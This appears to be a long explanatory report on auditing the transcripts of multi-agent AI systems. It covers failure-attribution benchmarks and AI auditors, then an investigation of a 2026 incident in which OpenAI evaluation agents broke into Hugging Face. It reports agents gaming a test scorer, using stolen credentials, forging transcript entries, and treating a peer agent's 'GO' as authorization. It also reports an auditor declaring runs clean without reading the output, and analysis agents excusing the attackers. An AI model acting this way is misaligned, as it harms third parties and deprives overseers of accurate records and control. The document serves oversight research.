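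Later tools did better. In computer-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, a program learns to rank the rest, and the lawyers correct it as it goes. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this method with people reading everything. On average, the assisted reviews found about 77% of the relevant documents, with people looking at only about 2% of all the documents, while the manual reviews found about 59%. The comparison used two of the most successful assisted teams, one of them from Cormack's own university, so a typical law firm might do worse.

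These tools still need someone to decide what counts as relevant. An investigator can train a program to find messages about the bakery's street only if they already suspect that the street mattered. It is also hard to show that the search missed nothing. If a person reads 1,000 of a million discarded messages and finds none that matter, the rest could still include 3,000 that do.

A committee of five rarely leaves a record too long to read. A fairer comparison for a hundred agents is a company with a hundred employees and all their e-mail, and the agents' transcripts are not obviously harder to read than that company's records.

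### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Defenders of transcripts can reply that AI can read them on people's behalf. A model can get through 100 million words, but it may not find the relevant ones. Researchers have tested this ability mostly on failures. They give a model the full record of a run in which a group of agents got a task wrong, and ask it to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, usually defined as the earliest error that led to the failure and was never corrected.

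The first widely used benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best of the original methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%.

Methods have improved a lot since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. The reviewing model gets detailed records of the linked steps and a brief outline of everything else. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer, this method identified the right agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 46.2%. The reviewer also had the correct answer to each task, which someone investigating a loan refusal wouldn't have.

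Those runs average only about 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failures that average 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. A later check corrected a different budget mistake but did not change the hotel total, so the plan looked checked but was still wrong.

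The scores below are the highest in these studies for failures that arose in ordinary runs. The best agent score and the best step score often come from different systems.

| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original methods | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 methods | 184 | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | About 220 | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 54.2% | 24.1% |
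| LongRCA Bench, smaller sample | 200 | 64.5% | 31.5% |

The scores for naming the agent at fault are less impressive than they look. In LongRCA Bench, a reviewer that ignored the transcript and always blamed the role most often at fault in that kind of task would be right 40.3% of the time. Naming the right agent also doesn't guarantee naming the right step. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model developed together with the software around it. On TraceElephant, that model named the right agent in 70.8% of runs but the right step in only 28.9%. The same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did better on steps (38.4%) but much worse on agents (47.0%).

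Stronger models help somewhat. On the 200-run sample, Zhang and colleagues' own method found the exact step 27.0% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model, and 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra, so the best models now available may do better.

A reviewer can be less accurate when given more of the transcript. When Luo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the complete text of every decision step in LongRCA Bench, it found the decisive step 17.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% when it had the selected steps and the outline. The complete text also used 2.3 times as many tokens. With selection, however, the reviewer can't choose a step that the method failed to link to the result.

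### People disagree about the decisive step too

Some of the low scores arise because the question does not always have a clear answer. Zhang and colleagues had 22 graduate students in computer science read the long runs and label them. When two students labelled the same run, they agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and threw out 60 of 1,200 runs, some because nobody could resolve the ambiguity.

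A reviewer that matches the final label 30% of the time does worse than one student trying to agree with another, but the gap is much smaller than the 30% figure suggests. The disagreement between students is another example of the problem of many hands. If a lead gives a vague instruction, a specialist misreads it and a checker approves the result without checking it properly, people can reasonably disagree about whose step was decisive.

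*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several perspectives on the same failure. In its test, models identify the steps that contributed, why each one did, and what the agent should have done. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores their answers against combined human judgments. Two other models, used as judges, ranked the reviewing models in much the same order. This makes the ranking more credible, but all three judges could share a mistake.

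Investigating the bakery's refusal also differs somewhat from finding an error. These tests start from a result that everyone knows is wrong, whereas both banks may have been right to refuse. If the cafés only slightly influenced the lead's reasoning, there may be no decisive step to find.

### Planted errors are much easier to find

Researchers can avoid arguments about where a run went wrong by introducing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then introducing an error.

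*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program on the 6,257 of these runs that have text records. The program compares the words and letter patterns in each step with those in the run's other steps and picks the most suspicious one. It found the exact step 90.9% of the time on these runs, but 27.1% of the time on TraceElephant's natural failures.

The program may have learned to recognize signs of planting more than signs of error. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, it still found 86.8% of the planted errors. When they tested it on types of agent system it hadn't seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of the runs, while always guessing the last step would have scored 49.4%. The natural failures also come from different tasks and give the program far fewer examples to learn from, so planting doesn't explain the whole gap. But a bank that tests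 its AI reviewer by planting a few suspicious messages should expect it to do worse on real ones.

### Making a review easy to check

A reviewer that is often wrong can still be useful if a person can quickly spot its errors. That depends on how the reviewer reports what it found.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns an agent's transcript into a graph that a person can read backwards from a conclusion. Each node is either a piece of work, such as a command and its output, or an object, such as a file or table. Labelled links show that a piece of work used a file, produced a table, checked a result or supports a claim. Someone who doubts a figure in the second bank's final memo could follow the links back to the accounts agent's calculation and then to the original accounts.

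The records in the graph deserve more trust than the links between them. Ordinary software copies the messages, tool calls and results from the transcript without interpreting them. An AI agent then decides which of these belong together and which support which claims. Kim and colleagues describe this added structure as an interpretation, separate from the underlying records. A link between the market agent's message and the refusal is therefore the tracing agent's opinion, and a missing link might mean only that the tracing agent overlooked a connection. The paper demonstrates the graph on a data analysis and a coding task, but doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes with it.

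Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how easy it is to check a review. They simulated office work by groups of agents, such as handling refunds and approving discounts, and had an AI auditor look for breaches of the organization's rules. For each finding, the auditor had to follow a strict format, stating where the agents' interaction went wrong, how the problem spread and what rule it broke, and citing the steps that showed this. A program then checked that every cited step existed and that every quotation matched its step word for word.

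In a comparison published in October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol audited 100 runs in this format, and 80 of its 81 findings had citations that the program could fully resolve. When the same model was given only a short request for a free-text report, 42 of its 87 findings did. The free-text reports quoted the transcript about ten times per run, but often did not cite the step a quotation came from.

Some of this difference is built in, because the strict format came with instructions on how to cite and a tool for checking the citations before submission. The format also made little difference to what the auditor noticed. In 44 runs, Ma and colleagues knew that a particular failure had occurred, and the auditor flagged it every time in both the strict format and free text. The strict format saves time for the person who checks the findings, and that time is the scarce resource here. At three minutes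 each, 81 findings take about four hours to check.

A citation can point to a real passage that doesn't support the claim. An audit of the bakery's loan refusal could accurately quote the market agent's remark about the cafés and still be wrong that the remark caused the refusal. Ma and colleagues assess separately whether the evidence supports the claim. In one experiment, they used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether the evidence supported the findings in runs where the failure they were looking for hadn't occurred. It approved all 110 of them. The findings may all have been sound, but this result gives little reassurance that the model would reject an unsupported one.

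Du and Chen go furthest, with a system designed for disputes over liability. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals the record so that later edits show. To explain a bad outcome, the system looks for the smallest set of messages that, if changed together, would have prevented it, and confirms this by running the agents again. Each message in the set gets a degree of responsibility

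ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| is the number of messages in the set and |W| is the number of other messages that have to stay fixed for the change to work. If the market agent's message about demand and the policy agent's message about the 1.25 rule were each enough to sink the bakery's application, only changing both would save it. X then contains two messages and W none, so each gets ½. A tester who removed one message at a time would have cleared them both.

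The guarantees depend on conditions that few organizations meet. The bank must be able to rerun its models exactly, which it can't do with rented models, and all influence between agents must pass through the recorded messages. The search also follows citations, so it relies heavily on agents citing everything they acted on. If a lead read about weak demand but cited only the 1.25 rule, that citation would have the same problems as any other stated reason.

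### Errors, bias and dishonesty in AI reviewers

A person can check some of the things that go wrong with an AI reviewer much more cheaply than others.

An auditor's false findings are its easiest errors to catch. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an agent for the personnel department asked a follow-up question, and an assistant then told an employee that the department had confirmed a colleague's move to another team. The auditor reported this and cited the steps. A person can read those steps and see within a minute or two that the department's agent had only asked a question. They could find out just as quickly if the auditor had made the problem up.

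Missed findings take much more work to check, because there is no flagged passage to open. The obvious test is to include runs with known problems and count how many the reviewer catches. Even a reviewer that catches 44 out of 44 could still miss up to 8% of similar cases, and the planted errors in *Who&When Pro* suggest that real problems can be much harder to catch than known ones.

The reviewer's own transcript can help explain why a review missed failures. When Ma and colleagues used Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, 97 of its 100 reports followed the required format, but it flagged only 18 of the 44 known failures. Its transcript showed that it would send a command to inspect the record, wait less than a second, and declare the run clean before the output arrived. Someone who had only the well-formatted reports could easily have believed that the organization had few problems.

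Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, and a person can test for it without much reading. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to favour their own outputs, so they don't let the agent that repairs a workflow decide whether the repair is acceptable. A bank could give its reviewer the same transcript twice, with the names of the underlying models swapped, and check whether the reviewer assigns blame differently. It could also include runs in which nobody was at fault. In a similar test by Du and Chen, the AI judges always named a culprit for genuine accidents. Such tests take a lot of computing time but little human time, and they find only the biases somebody thought to test for.

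Using a second reviewer model from another company helps with both omissions and bias. In 93 of the same 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on whether there was a problem, and Kimi K2.6 agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol in 86. A person can then concentrate on the disagreements. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two models may have learned the same blind spots from similar training data. A copy of the model that wrote the transcript would be a poor second reviewer because it is likely to leave out the same things as obvious.

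**Dishonesty** is the hardest to check. A reviewer that wanted to protect another agent could accurately report forty minor problems and leave out the important one. A citation check would find nothing invented, and the omission would look just like an honest mistake. None of these benchmarks includes a reviewer that is trying to deceive, so they can't show how often a person would notice. Astra's success at evading a monitor when told to is a reason for concern. Testing a reviewer on known cases may not expose dishonesty either if the reviewer can recognize a test, as Astra often could.

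The investigators of the July 2026 break-in, who relied heavily on analysis agents, had to accept some of this uncertainty. A bank with 400 refusals could have someone read a few of the transcripts in full and compare them with the AI reviewer's reports. This would soon expose a reviewer that usually leaves things out. But if the reviewer left things out for only four of the 400, reading ten transcripts would take a person a hundred hours and give about a 10% chance of picking any of those four.

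## What investigators recovered from the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI produced a record far longer than any in the tests of AI reviewers. About 700 of them had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and three outsiders had to work out what the agents had done and why. Their investigation is probably the closest so far to a field test of whether outsiders can understand a large group of agents from its transcripts.

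### The break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. Many of the agents had exercises that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises.

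Agents that were stuck noticed other agents fetching software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, one of them used the store to post a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon found a way to work out the flag for any exercise without doing it. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer.

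On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined an attack on the company's servers. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. The scorer the agents feared didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had already worked out.

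Hugging Face had no access to the transcripts and knew much less. It didn't know who was responsible when it announced on 16 July that "an autonomous AI agent" had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Three visits

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had cut up to post them, and the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

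Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimated that the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

They had originally planned a single visit of two days.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say afterwards |
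|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A partial account, with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | How the agents communicated and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who organized the work, what the main projects were, and that some entries in the transcripts were false |

The first 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, were a poor sample. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but they could match only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied their transcripts too.

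The larger set of records changed the investigators' account. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was an agent's name, and it usually referred to the agent that had organized much of the work. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report would have left out the main organizer.

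### Who told whom to do what

With the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages and had an analysis agent look for the point at which an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and only the agent for six more. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action is probably between 86% and 97%.

Tracing a message this way lets an investigator read what the sender was thinking beforehand and what the recipients did next. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and carried on. If this had been a human group, its e-mails might have included the order but probably not the doubts that preceded it.

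Wijk and colleagues also reconstructed a chain of command that nobody had designed. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer called itself PHASEONE, followed by a number that OpenAI has removed. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that started with the newcomer.

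The investigators learned some things that the agents involved didn't know. The agent that started the board apparently believed the others had thought of messaging independently, but they had found its messages and copied it. An inquiry that relied on interviews might have got the wrong answer from its most important witness.

Wijk and colleagues could even trace how a small custom, the personal mailbox, spread among the agents. The first agent to set one up, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the board had become too cluttered. The next day, an agent looked inside another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would use the new convention. The investigators could therefore tell copying from independent invention, which is often hard to do for a custom in a human office.

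The closest thing to a committee decision came when an agent asked the board for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. This restraint was odd, since the agents had already taken over someone else's computer to get that far. The proposal, the objection and its effect are all in the record.

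The investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened, because each transcript gave only an approximate start and end time for the run. They based their estimates on moments when the agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from neighbouring ones, the median error was 12 seconds, though one estimate was off by about nine hours.

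A nearly complete record can also support a claim that something rarely happened. Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. After discarding false alarms, they had between three and six cases, and none of those agents warned anyone. Committee minutes could never support a claim like that, although the claim depends on the model not having missed many cases.

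### From stealing answers to learning how the test was scored

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as a theft of answers, writing on 21 July that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They compared why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour on 11 July. An analysis agent read the transcripts and noted every reason it found, so most agents appear in several rows.

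| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts at the exercises | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

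The analysis agent also chose a main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer as the motive for around 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30.

The table is weaker evidence than its exact numbers make it seem. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully, and they believe the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for the solution it contained, or to see how the scorer had treated that attempt. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. The table also counts only stated reasons, and an agent that mentioned the scorer might have joined anyway because everyone else was joining.

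The agents' actions are better evidence for the new explanation. OpenAI found that in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, which makes little sense if their only goal was to get answers. The agent that organized much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's network might lead to the programs in the exercises. It seems to have dropped the idea when the agents it had assigned to look found no connection. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.

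OpenAI has adopted the new explanation only in part. In its August blog post, it still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going. In its technical report, published the same day, it describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both groups had access to the transcripts but described the motive differently.

Investigators could help settle the matter by running a replay in which they truthfully tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then seeing whether the agents still attack. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

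OpenAI did find two things that made such behaviour more likely. The first was being given an exercise that no model had solved. There were 198 of these, and they made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. But agents with hard exercises may also have worked for longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. The second was running without ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, adding these could reduce models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results suggest how to prevent another attack, but they can't show why any particular agent joined this one.

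### Gaps, side channels and false entries

Most transcripts are missing a little of what the agent did. The agents' computers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Some transcripts also stop too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

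The agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside file-sharing services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through its software store. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

False entries are a more unusual problem. Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false results of this kind. All those the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" with no pause. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler forgeries and found none, but a good forgery would be hard to find. Their first search for deception had missed the practice altogether,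 and a later search aimed at tampering still missed some cases.

The agents' chain of thought helped investigators a great deal, although it was often incomplete in the experiments with planted hints. Some of the recorded actions were false, and investigators could identify them because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were faking and why. A search for agents that planned to falsify their own reasoning found none. The agents also seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

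OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with the other official account of 96 altered transcripts, unless the two accounts describe different logs.

OpenAI controlled what outsiders could see. It chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. They state that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while negotiating the edits, they were aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders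 in.

Platformer describes the access as a voluntary step by OpenAI. A commenter on the forum version of the report by Wijk and colleagues wanted something closer to the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, with the law requiring it if companies won't agree. Similarly, the bakery owner could learn only what the second bank let her see, however complete its transcripts were.

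### Analysis agents that took the attackers' side

The analysis agents reduced 27 years of reading to well over 1,000 pages of reports. In six days, the three investigators didn't have time to use much of this material, including most of the results of two searches about how the agents under study formed teams and ran joint projects.

The reports also contained mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

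A less obvious problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board where the other attackers were, so the approval had come from them.

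GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a neutral reader, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

Another drawback of delegated reading, Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph*, is that a model told to answer certain questions answers only those, whereas someone who reads the documents personally comes away with new ones. The false entries are a partial example. The investigators had asked about deception in general, and didn't learn that they needed to ask about forged tool calls until they followed up on the results. Better prompts can help, but somebody has to think of them.

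### Greenblatt's conclusion and the opposite one

Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis. His main conclusion is that nobody has good methods for understanding or overseeing what "swarms" of AI agents do and are trying to achieve. The AI agents used for the analysis were about as capable as the agents they studied, but that wasn't enough, because each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and might struggle to get informative work out of agents it delegated to. Even with nearly all the transcripts, the investigators did not understand several key points reasonably well until the last day. Greenblatt thinks that agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted goals is growing faster than people's ability to understand what they are doing, even with AI help.

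He also lists four things that made this case easier than future ones are likely to be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, and future agents may do so almost entirely in activations.
- Future incidents may be much larger, for example if teams of agents run entire companies.
- The agents weren't generally much more capable than people.
- The investigators had no strong reason to think that their analysis agents would sabotage the work.

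In six days on site, three investigators established the order of events among 1,200 agents, identified the main organizers and the sender of almost any message they picked, and learned what many of the agents were thinking when they joined. Few inquiries into a human group of that size could recover as much in that time. Interviewing 1,200 people for an hour each would take one interviewer 150 working days, and many of them would have forgotten things or have reasons not to tell the truth. Greenblatt thinks the team mapped out the overall story and got a pretty good picture of some important topics, such as whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted.

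The six-day figure, though, leaves out the days the investigators spent writing elsewhere, the time OpenAI's staff spent assembling data, and $400,000 of machine reading. The investigators also relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack. Nobody has given a human inquiry the same resources and compared the results, so the hopeful conclusion rests on the common experience that such inquiries are slow.

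The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different jobs. Greenblatt is thinking of an overseer, who has to understand a group of agents in time to stop them. An inquiry, such as a regulator's examination of last year's loan refusals, is easier because it can take weeks and still be useful.

Besides the problem with the reading tools, OpenAI's staff had no chain-of-thought monitors running on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, though it had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed or failed to act on several signs. One team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents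 were exchanging messages in the same way, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. When a more serious alert came on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't realize what the message board meant.

The decision on 27 June also allows a small comparison between agents and people in the same incident. An outsider can read why one agent vetoed an e-mail to a dataset's owner. OpenAI's account of the alert gives the on-call team's advice but no reasons for it, even though that advice mattered far more than the veto. The comparison isn't a fair test, because OpenAI may have unpublished records, and its response process was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. But it suggests that in an organization of people and agents, the people's reasons could be harder to get.

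### How far a swarm resembles a designed organization

A bank that set up a team of agents would avoid many of the obstacles in this case. The Hugging Face attackers had to fit their messages into folder names, which encouraged dense jargon. They chose their own names and sometimes confused who had written what. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A bank could give its agents fixed identities, a proper message system and a timestamped log. OpenAI already trains its models to use an official collaboration tool that lets a model start a few helpers and exchange messages with them. The bank's agents would also have less reason to forge their transcripts, unless they thought someone was grading them.

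In other respects the swarm was easier to investigate than a bank's agents would be. Wijk and colleagues had the raw chain of thought, which a bank that rents its model doesn't get. They also knew that something had gone wrong, roughly when, and who the victim was. If a bank's agents slowly became less willing to lend to small food shops, investigators would have no break-in to start from, and perhaps nobody would investigate at all.

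It is also debatable whether the swarm was an organization. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute between people who see the start of a machine civilization, with its own institutions and self-sacrifice, and security sceptics who see badly isolated software and exposed credentials. The agents divided up work and followed orders, which fits the first view. But OpenAI notes that they also got in one another's way, and that one group ignored another's requests to pause.

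No agent or group of agents decided on behalf of the swarm to attack Hugging Face. The agent that started the board mentioned a dataset there that it couldn't open. Another agent found credentials and then a first way in, a third got much further, and hundreds of others joined because the attack looked promising. The swarm may therefore have had no single reason for the attack beyond its members' individual reasons. At the second bank, by contrast, the lead agent has to write a memo refusing the loan, so an investigator can work backwards from that memo.

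## What a human committee's record leaves out

An incomplete AI transcript can still be a better record than a human committee's. Comparing the two requires knowing how much the committee's record leaves out, and how much of that an investigator can recover by asking the people who were there.

### What members know without saying

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't say how. He thought they rely on details such as the shape of the nose while attending to the face as a whole. Attending to the details instead can spoil a performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about her fingers.

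An experienced loan officer may read an application in much the same way. She relies on hundreds of old files and on how the owner answered her questions, but all she notices is that the business seems shaky. If someone asks her why, she looks for a reason that is easy to name, such as a thin margin. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* quotes a researcher who thinks that much depends on the first few seconds, and that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-groomed applicant than to a dishevelled one.

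In a committee, some of this knowledge belongs to the group. Suppose a member of the first bank's committee says "it's another seasonal one". The other four had the same training and have seen the same loans go bad, so they know what she means without an explanation. Nobody checks the analyst's forecast either, because she has been right for ten years. Her reputation is then one of the reasons for the decision, though no one mentions it. Tone can also change the meaning of a remark, so "that's an interesting valuation" can be praise or a warning.

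Even a word-for-word record would miss most of this, and courts act on that assumption. Appeal judges can read the trial transcript, but they are reluctant to overturn the trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because the trial judge saw the witness in person.

Conversations before the meeting are easier to recover than the loan officer's impression of the owner. If the chair phones two members the night before and they agree to refuse the loan, they have put their reasons into words, and an investigator can ask about them. The members may have forgotten the call or prefer not to mention it. But the loan officer can't fully report her impression even if she wants to, because she never put it into words.

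Agents that are copies of one model also share unstated background through their weights. But they can't settle a matter privately beforehand if the bank logs every channel they can use.

### What goes into minutes

The official minutes of British Cabinet meetings usually list the points ministers made without saying who made them, so a reader can't tell which ministers took which side in a disagreement. The Cabinet Secretary heard the whole discussion and for decades also kept handwritten notebooks that named the speakers, but the National Archives began to release these only in 2006.

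Minutes can also leave out what happened before the meeting. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) studied detailed board minutes from companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards were given only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. Somebody had presumably considered other options before the meeting, but the minutes don't show who dropped them or why, or whether directors had raised objections privately.

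Secretaries also write with readers in mind. A secretary who knows that a rejected applicant may complain has good reason to record the 1.25 rule and leave out a remark about two failed cafés. The members then approve the draft, so each has a chance to remove anything embarrassing.

The most direct way to measure what minutes omit is to compare them with a recording of the same meeting. Few committees allow this comparison, though the US Federal Reserve eventually publishes transcripts as well as minutes. The best comparison of participants' memories with a recording comes from the White House in 1962.

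### Kennedy's tapes and his advisers' memoirs

In October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President Kennedy set up a group of advisers known as ExComm. He secretly recorded many of their meetings. His brother Robert, the attorney general, knew about the recorder, but most of the others did not.

For years, the best-known inside account of the Cuban missile crisis was *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death. Sheldon Stern, then the historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes of its meetings. He recalls in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that he at first assumed the memoir was basically accurate. By the time he wrote *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, he had rejected Robert Kennedy's portrait of himself as a dove.

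One of the memoir's claims is easy to check against the tapes. Robert Kennedy wrote that in the first five days the group spent more time on one moral question than on any other single matter. The question was whether a powerful country should attack a small one without warning. History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* calls this "absolutely false", because on the tapes it isn't even one of the dominant themes. On the first day, Robert Kennedy himself wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an attack, and suggested that they "sink the *Maine* again or something". (The loss of the battleship *Maine* had helped to start a war with Spain in 1898.)

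"Absolutely" may be too strong. Some of that week's discussions took place at the State Department, where there was no recorder, and according to notes from one of them, he warned against a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. He probably remembered a real argument and exaggerated its importance.

Other participants' accounts have similar problems. Stern has chapters on the "mythmaking" of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the "selective memory" of the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Another chapter is about a story in which the advisers resolved the crisis with a clever trick, which was to accept a mild private letter from the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, and ignore the tougher public one that followed. The second letter demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. On the tapes, the president keeps coming back to the idea of trading those missiles, and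 most of his advisers object.

The tapes don't contain the decision to make that trade. About nine people made it at an unrecorded meeting in the Oval Office on the evening of 27 October, without the rest of ExComm. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and that they wouldn't tell the others. The remaining members therefore didn't know about an important part of the settlement, and could honestly have told an inquiry that there was no deal.

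*Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, also concealed the deal. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put the memoir together. In 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had cut the passages that made the deal explicit.

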